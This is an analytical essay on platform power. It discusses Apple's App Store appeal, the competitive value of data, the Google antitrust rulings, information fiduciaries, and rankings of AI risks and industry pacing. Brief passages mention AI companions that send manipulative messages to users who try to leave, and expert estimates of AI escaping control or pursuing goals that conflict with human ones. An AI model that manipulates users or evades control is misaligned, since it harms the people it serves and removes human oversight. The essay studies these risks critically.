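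The US Supreme Court has agreed to hear Apple's appeal, as Constantin reported in *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding* (2026). Apple asks whether a court can punish it for charging a commission that the original order never mentioned, and whether an order won by Epic alone should protect every other developer, according to Tsai's *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling* (2026). The justices will hear the case on 11 January 2027, and for now US developers can link to outside payment without a fee, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

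Apple reasonably argues that somebody must pay for its software tools and for checking apps, and those checks might well stop another app like Kogan's. But that doesn't make 27 percent a fair commission on purchases made through an external link. Even under a court order, Apple wrote the detailed rules, which cancelled most of the order's benefit for more than a year.

Epic could also afford to fight because iPhones and iPads brought in only about 7 percent of Fortnite's revenue, according to trial figures, as most players used consoles or computers. A small developer that sells only through the App Store could hardly have gone without it for nearly five years, as Epic did in the United States.

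### Does the firm with the most data win?

Apple's hold over developers comes more from its position than from its data. For advertising platforms, though, Iansiti and Lakhani expected in 2017 that the advantage would keep growing with the number of users, partly because larger platforms could target ads better. Iansiti was much less worried about this by 2021, when he argued in *The Value of Data and Its Impact on Competition* (Iansiti, 2021) that a lead in data "does not necessarily lock out competitors". The paper appeared first at Harvard and then in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do?* (2021), a CPI Antitrust Chronicle issue about splitting up large companies.

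Iansiti thinks regulators pay too much attention to how much data a firm has, and proposes four things to examine instead. The first is quality, which includes whether the data is accurate and recent. Facebook found that its ad-ranking models got worse within hours if it didn't refresh them, so an old archive may be worth little. The second is scale, or how much each additional piece of data improves the product. The third is scope, or whether the firm can reuse the data for other purposes or combine it with other data. The fourth is uniqueness, since a rival may be able to buy similar data or reach the same insights without it.

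The argument about scale relies on research into how algorithms learn. With very little data, each new example helps a lot. After that the gains shrink, and eventually more data makes no difference. In machine translation, for example, performance improves roughly with the square root of the number of examples:

performance ∝ √(number of examples)

Under this rule, a firm with a hundred times as much data as its rival performs ten times as well, and one more example improves its performance a tenth as much as it would the rival's. This weakens the idea that the leader pulls ahead ever faster, but the lead is still large. The smaller firm can close it only by getting enough data to reach the point where performance levels off. Iansiti concedes in a footnote that, with a lot of engineering work and good new data, gains can stay more nearly proportional to the amount of data.

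His first case is Netflix, which had more than 200 million users and one of the best recommendation systems. Its share of the global streaming market still fell from 29 to 20 percent during 2020, as companies such as Disney and Apple entered. The example shows that data alone doesn't protect a company's market share. But the newcomers included some of the richest companies in the world, Disney owned films that people already wanted to watch, and viewers can easily subscribe to two services. The case is much weaker evidence that a start-up with no films and no money could compete.

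Later events have weakened the second case. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, yet its valuation fell from $175 billion to $30 billion between 2018 and 2020 while rivals raised money. Iansiti argued that this was because the remaining problems were rare events and lessons from one city often don't carry over to another. His two main examples of strong competitors were Cruise and Argo AI. Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo now carries paying passengers in several cities. Its falling valuation in 2020 was a poor guide to which company would win, though its data may not be the reason it survived, since it also had Alphabet's money.

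In his work on online advertising, Iansiti distinguishes facts that change slowly, such as a person's age, from facts that change quickly, such as their location. He argues that many firms can buy or infer the slow-changing facts, and that the fast-changing ones lose their value so soon that a large archive gives little advantage. That is a fair point about archives, but a platform that billions of people use every day also has the largest supply of fresh data.

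Courts have given Iansiti's view some support. In 2025 a federal judge in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the advertising technology market, largely by tying its own tools together. That conduct concerns control more than data. She later refused to break up the business and instead limited how far Google can favour itself, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports.

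The two positions can mostly be reconciled. "Not necessarily" allows for markets where data does keep rivals out, and a hub can control access to customers whether or not it has the best data. Economists Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, interviewed in PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the 'Data Equals Power' Narrative*, likewise say the effect on competition depends on how a firm uses its data, not just on how much it has. But the general claim that an advertising platform's advantage keeps growing as it adds users doesn't hold. If the learning curve flattens, at least the part of the advantage that comes from better targeting must flatten too.

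Iansiti's clients had a stake in this question. In the first footnote of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle version, he discloses that he and Keystone had consulted for Facebook and most other technology platforms, as well as the US Justice Department and the European Commission. The footnote doesn't name a funder for the paper. Iansiti thanks Rohit Chatterjee, a Keystone partner, for help with the analysis, and Chatterjee promoted the paper to litigators and regulators in *New Research Establishes First Data Value Framework*. Keystone has also worked against a platform, when Epic hired it for a case against Google in Australia, according to Keystone's *Newsroom*. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to compare it with evidence that both sides had a chance to challenge.

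In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the Google search case that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that data from users improves a search engine at every stage, and that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing would in more than 17 years. In a sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93 percent appeared only on Google and about 5 percent only on Bing.

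Those figures matter because search engines still lack data on rare searches. Iansiti's framework allows for this, since he says rare cases can be both valuable and hard to collect. But he treats this mainly as a problem for self-driving cars, and gives Google searches as an example of something that can tolerate occasional failures. Mehta found that rare searches are an important part of search quality and that Google's size gives it a large advantage in answering them.

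Google's data was also hard for anyone else to get, partly because Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Default status brought in more searches, which improved the results and increased advertising revenue, and Google used that revenue to pay for the next contracts. This is close to the loop Iansiti and Lakhani described in 2017, except that Google had to keep paying to maintain it.

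In September 2025 Judge Mehta banned Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He didn't make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default status, partly because chatbots such as ChatGPT had become serious competition. Their makers had built them without Google's record of searches, which fits Iansiti's point that a rival may find another way to the same result.

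Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won through "competition on the merits", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states want the payments banned because they say Google can otherwise use profits from its past conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google and the Justice Department have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. Google also objects that sharing search data would endanger users' privacy. This objection serves Google's interests, but it is hard to dismiss after Cambridge Analytica. Much will depend on how thoroughly Google must remove personal details before competitors receive the data.

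## Who should take responsibility, and the objections to the authors' answer

Iansiti and Lakhani put the greatest responsibility on hub firms, the most powerful companies. They think these firms have an ethical duty to keep their networks healthy and would be foolish not to. In the essay that Keystone republished, Iansiti calls this "the only way to preserve a networked business for the long term". If a hub firm harms its communities, he expects users to leave, competitors to attack, partners to get out of the way and governments to intervene, until the firm fails. He says Google was following a keystone strategy when it invested in removing bias from its algorithms, and Facebook when it took down harmful videos.

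Iansiti gave more practical advice in his February 2020 interview with The Enterprisers Project. He told technology managers to design ethical solutions "from the ground up" and to take a collective view by considering everyone a decision affects. Even a routine decision at Ant Financial, which had close to 1.4 billion customers, could affect a sizeable part of humanity. He wanted regulators to know more about philosophy, economics, engineering and data analysis. He also wanted users to organise, because "a few regulators are not enough" to keep up with trillion-dollar companies. "We need billions of people connected together," he said, but he didn't explain how they would reach agreement.

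Lakhani made similar points on his own that August, telling Heuer (2020) in *Having an AI strategy is essential to survival* that boards and managers couldn't leave the ethics to the next generation of leaders. He also thought the largest platforms were turning into utilities, and expected governments to regulate them to some degree.

So neither man thinks companies can be trusted to do all this unsupervised. But much of their argument still depends on the claim about self-interest, since it is the reason they give companies for acting before anyone forces them to.

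### When good conduct pays

A company that cares only about profit will prevent a harm when the part of the harm that comes back to it exceeds the cost of prevention:

share of the harm that returns to the firm × total harm > cost of prevention

Suppose, with invented numbers, that prevention would cost a firm $100 million and avoid $500 million of harm, 10 percent of which the firm would otherwise bear through lost business or penalties. Doing nothing would cost the firm $50 million, so prevention would leave it $50 million worse off, even though society as a whole would be $400 million better off. The firm would gain from prevention only if it bore more than 20 percent of the harm.

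Iansiti's claim is about the long term, and some harm does take years to affect the company that caused it. But the delay also makes the harm easier for the company to ignore. If the $50 million is ten years away, a company that discounts future money at 8 percent a year values it at only about $23 million today.

A company can bear only a small share of the harm it causes, as happened with Equifax, one of Iansiti's own examples. The people in its files had never signed up, so they couldn't leave after the 2017 breach. Its paying customers are largely lenders and other businesses that want complete credit records, and Equifax remains one of the three main US credit bureaus. Of the four punishments Iansiti expects, only government action clearly followed. If the average person suffered harm worth $40 in time, worry and fraud (another invented figure), Equifax bore about a tenth of it through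 the minimum settlement of about $4 per person.

Facebook users who leave can't take their friends with them. The company's revenue grew by 37 percent in 2018, the year the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. In July 2020 more than a thousand advertisers boycotted Facebook over hate speech on the platform, but revenue that quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier.

Platforms can also harm people who don't use them and so can't respond by closing an account. A baby too young for a measles vaccine, for example, can catch the disease from someone who believed a false post. Other harm stays hidden. If a biased screening tool rejects a job applicant, the applicant will rarely find out why, so the employer hears no complaint and the toolmaker loses no business.

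The claim is more convincing when companies can prevent harm at little expense, because then even a small share of the harm coming back to them is reason enough to act. The 2024 experiment with alternative feed rankings reduced polarization without reducing engagement, and a simple instruction to be accurate made chatbots much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Companies may well have neglected many such fixes, and Iansiti's argument is useful for persuading them to look.

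The best reply on Iansiti's behalf is that regulation and public anger can raise the returning share, and his account includes both government intervention and users leaving. In the example, a regulator would have to add just over $50 million to the firm's expected costs. If it discovered only one in four such harms, the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

This reply works, but it changes the argument by making the profitability of good conduct depend on legal penalties, which companies can lobby to keep low. A purely self-interested firm would do so whenever lobbying cost less than prevention. Iansiti calls caring for a network an ethical responsibility as well as a business necessity, but the essay includes no guidance for managers when the two conflict.

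Iansiti's consulting work for Facebook and other technology platforms is a reason for caution about his examples, though it doesn't affect the logic of the self-interest argument, which anyone can check. He presents Google and Facebook as companies already doing the right thing, and cites Facebook's "massive resources" for tackling fake news and harmful posts but gives no evidence of results. However, he also calls for more expert regulators, which he would be unlikely to do if he only wanted to please those clients.

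### A legal duty of loyalty

Iansiti says his keystone idea is "related" to a proposal by the law professors Jack Balkin of Yale and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. They want companies that collect personal data to become information fiduciaries. Like doctors and lawyers, these companies would have a duty not to use the information people entrust to them against those people's interests.

The two ideas have less in common than Iansiti suggests. Zittrain explains in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018) that a fiduciary must put the other person's interests first when the two conflict, and he presents the proposal as a way to correct "a clear market failure". A keystone firm protects its users because it expects to benefit, but a fiduciary has to protect them even at a loss. If the $500 million of harm in the example fell on users, a fiduciary couldn't excuse itself by saying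 that prevention would cost the company more than it saved.

The original version, proposed in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* (Balkin and Zittrain, 2016), was voluntary. Companies could promise to protect people's data, disclose breaches, avoid unfair discrimination and pass data only to others who accepted similar rules. In return, federal law would override many state and local privacy laws, giving companies one set of rules to follow. A company that refused would be no worse off than before. Balkin wrote in *A Grand Bargain to Protect Digital Privacy* (Balkinization, 2016) that the same offer could cover algorithms used in finance, marketing and hiring.

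Balkin (2020) later went further in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, proposing that companies owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty that "run with the data". Anyone who received the data would have to be equally trustworthy and accept the same legal duties. Under that rule, Facebook would have had to bind Aleksandr Kogan to those duties before his quiz app collected anything, instead of relying on its own terms of service. Balkin would make platforms accept these duties in exchange for their legal immunity for what users post. Platforms would also have to let other applications connect to theirs and let regulators inspect their algorithms.

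Balkin extends the duties to anyone whose data a platform collects, including people who never signed up. That would seem to cover the people in Equifax's files, but a credit bureau doesn't depend on immunity for users' posts, so offering that immunity in exchange for accepting the duties gives the government little leverage over it.

The main critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) warned that the proposal could make people complacent about the platforms' power. They set out their main objections in a summary for a symposium on the paper:

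- Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Only advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little economic reason to put users first.
- A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient. Facebook doesn't need to track people across the internet to let them send messages, and does so because that is the price it has chosen.
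- Patients broadly understand what they are agreeing to. Surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests.

Balkin replied that the duties are fully consistent with what managers owe shareholders. That seems right if a statute imposes them, because directors may pursue profit only within the law. A duty of loyalty would limit Facebook much as a pollution rule limits a factory. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, calls the objection "partly addressed".

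The objection about advertising is harder to answer. Balkin himself wrote in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* that trading free services for personal data encourages companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" their users. A strict duty of loyalty might rule out much of that business, while a lenient one would change very little. According to Khan and Pozen, Balkin had explicitly ruled out dismantling advertising based on people's behaviour. In his 2020 essay, he wrote that the duties would "transform existing business models", but someone would still have to decide how much those models must change.

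Khan and Pozen would rather limit the dominance of the largest firms. In a passage quoted in Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*, they argue that this could make companies compete on privacy and limit how far a single security failure spreads. Balkin agrees that competition law is necessary, but says that on its own it could make some threats to privacy worse. Judge Mehta's later order that Google share its search data is a good example, and duties that bind whoever receives the data would ease the privacy problem it raises.

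The idea has influenced draft laws more than court decisions. Harold Feld observed in LPE Project's *Privacy legislation not common law duties* that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and he thought the idea would be more useful as a framework for legislation. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* describes national privacy regulation in the United States as unlikely in the near term.

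### Harm as a side effect or as the business

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Iansiti's business school, gives a much darker account in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that companies such as Google and Facebook take far more data about people's behaviour than they need to run their services. They use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to businesses that want to influence that behaviour. In her account, more intrusive tracking improves the predictions, and steering people's behaviour makes it more predictable.

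Iansiti and Lakhani mostly treat harm as a side effect of scale. Zuboff argues that the loss of privacy is how the company causing it makes its money, so making networks healthier can reduce profits. Her view explains more about targeted advertising, and about the AI companions that send manipulative messages when a user tries to leave. It explains much less about Equifax or CrowdStrike, since neither company gained anything from its failure. It also doesn't fit Apple's App Store commission, which comes from control over access to customers. Iansiti and Lakhani's theory covers more kinds of harm, but it is too optimistic about the harms that companies profit from.

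A different objection is that technology changes society more slowly than its makers expect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials still take years, so someone has to work out how to make testing faster while keeping it safe.

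This can be true even if digital firms have escaped the old limits on growth. In a single afternoon Facebook can change what billions of people see, while the agencies that oversee it still need months to hire an engineer or years to finish an investigation. That difference in speed makes Iansiti's call for more capable regulators more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues also want existing institutions to reform. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience would reduce the $500 million of harm in the example, but it wouldn't give the firm any more reason to prevent the remaining harm.

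### How experts now rank the risks

The book's chapter on ethics was about ordinary algorithms, and much of the debate has since moved to AI that could escape human control or help people cause mass harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for the period 2025 to 2030. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons before each revision. They scored severity from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments took no new precautions.

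| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | In Chapter 8's plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | No |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Partly, under data security |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | Yes |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Yes |

Discrimination and loss of privacy fell outside the top five. The chapter therefore anticipated some of experts' main worries today, but not dangerous AI itself. The experts estimated about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, or 9 percent if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions.

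The order of the top five means little because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The percentages are also not very reliable, since most of these people study AI risks for a living, which may make them more worried than other experts, and they don't have a record of accurate forecasting. A scale that runs up to a million deaths also suits weapons better than discrimination, which can do great damage without looking like a catastrophe.

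The experts judged users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and put the main responsibility on governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. That largely matches Iansiti and Lakhani's view of who should act. But Saeri and colleagues see a conflict between the interests of developers and society, while Iansiti sees a shared interest. A developer that slows down to improve safety loses ground to competitors, and only a small share of the benefit returns to it because most goes to society at large.

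The survey also points to a problem with the 2017 article's remedy, which was to have more hubs competing in each sector. More rivals would give app developers and customers alternatives and help with the concentration of power, but they could also increase the pressure on AI companies to release systems before they are safe.

### Voluntary restraint and law

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has long hoped for something close to a keystone strategy for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes trying to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and a careful company can still succeed commercially. By September 2026 he had concluded that investing in safety wasn't enough and that companies also had to slow the improvement of their models. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026)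 that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No security incident prompted the delay. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

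The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks that figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group expects more from another Anthropic experiment, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to help build better ones. If Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

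These estimates come from a model of events that haven't happened, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than three days. But one company's pause seems unlikely to slow the whole industry much while its competitors carry on.

Amodei seems to agree, because he also wants laws. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the access employees have. He thinks federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Balkin and Zittrain's 2016 bargain offered companies nearly the opposite, relief from state rules in return for good behaviour.

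Laws can also be delayed. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit decisions. Their developers must check training data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight and protect the systems against attack. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in July an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules. The European Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready, which is the shortage of regulatory expertise Iansiti complained about in 2020.

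Anthropic could change its own plans within weeks, whereas Europe's main duties for high-risk systems will arrive more than three years after the Act came into force. But the Act will bind careless companies as well as careful ones, and no company can drop its duties when a competitor pulls ahead. Europe's existing laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime, but they are weak against hidden harm because they often depend on somebody noticing the harm and complaining.
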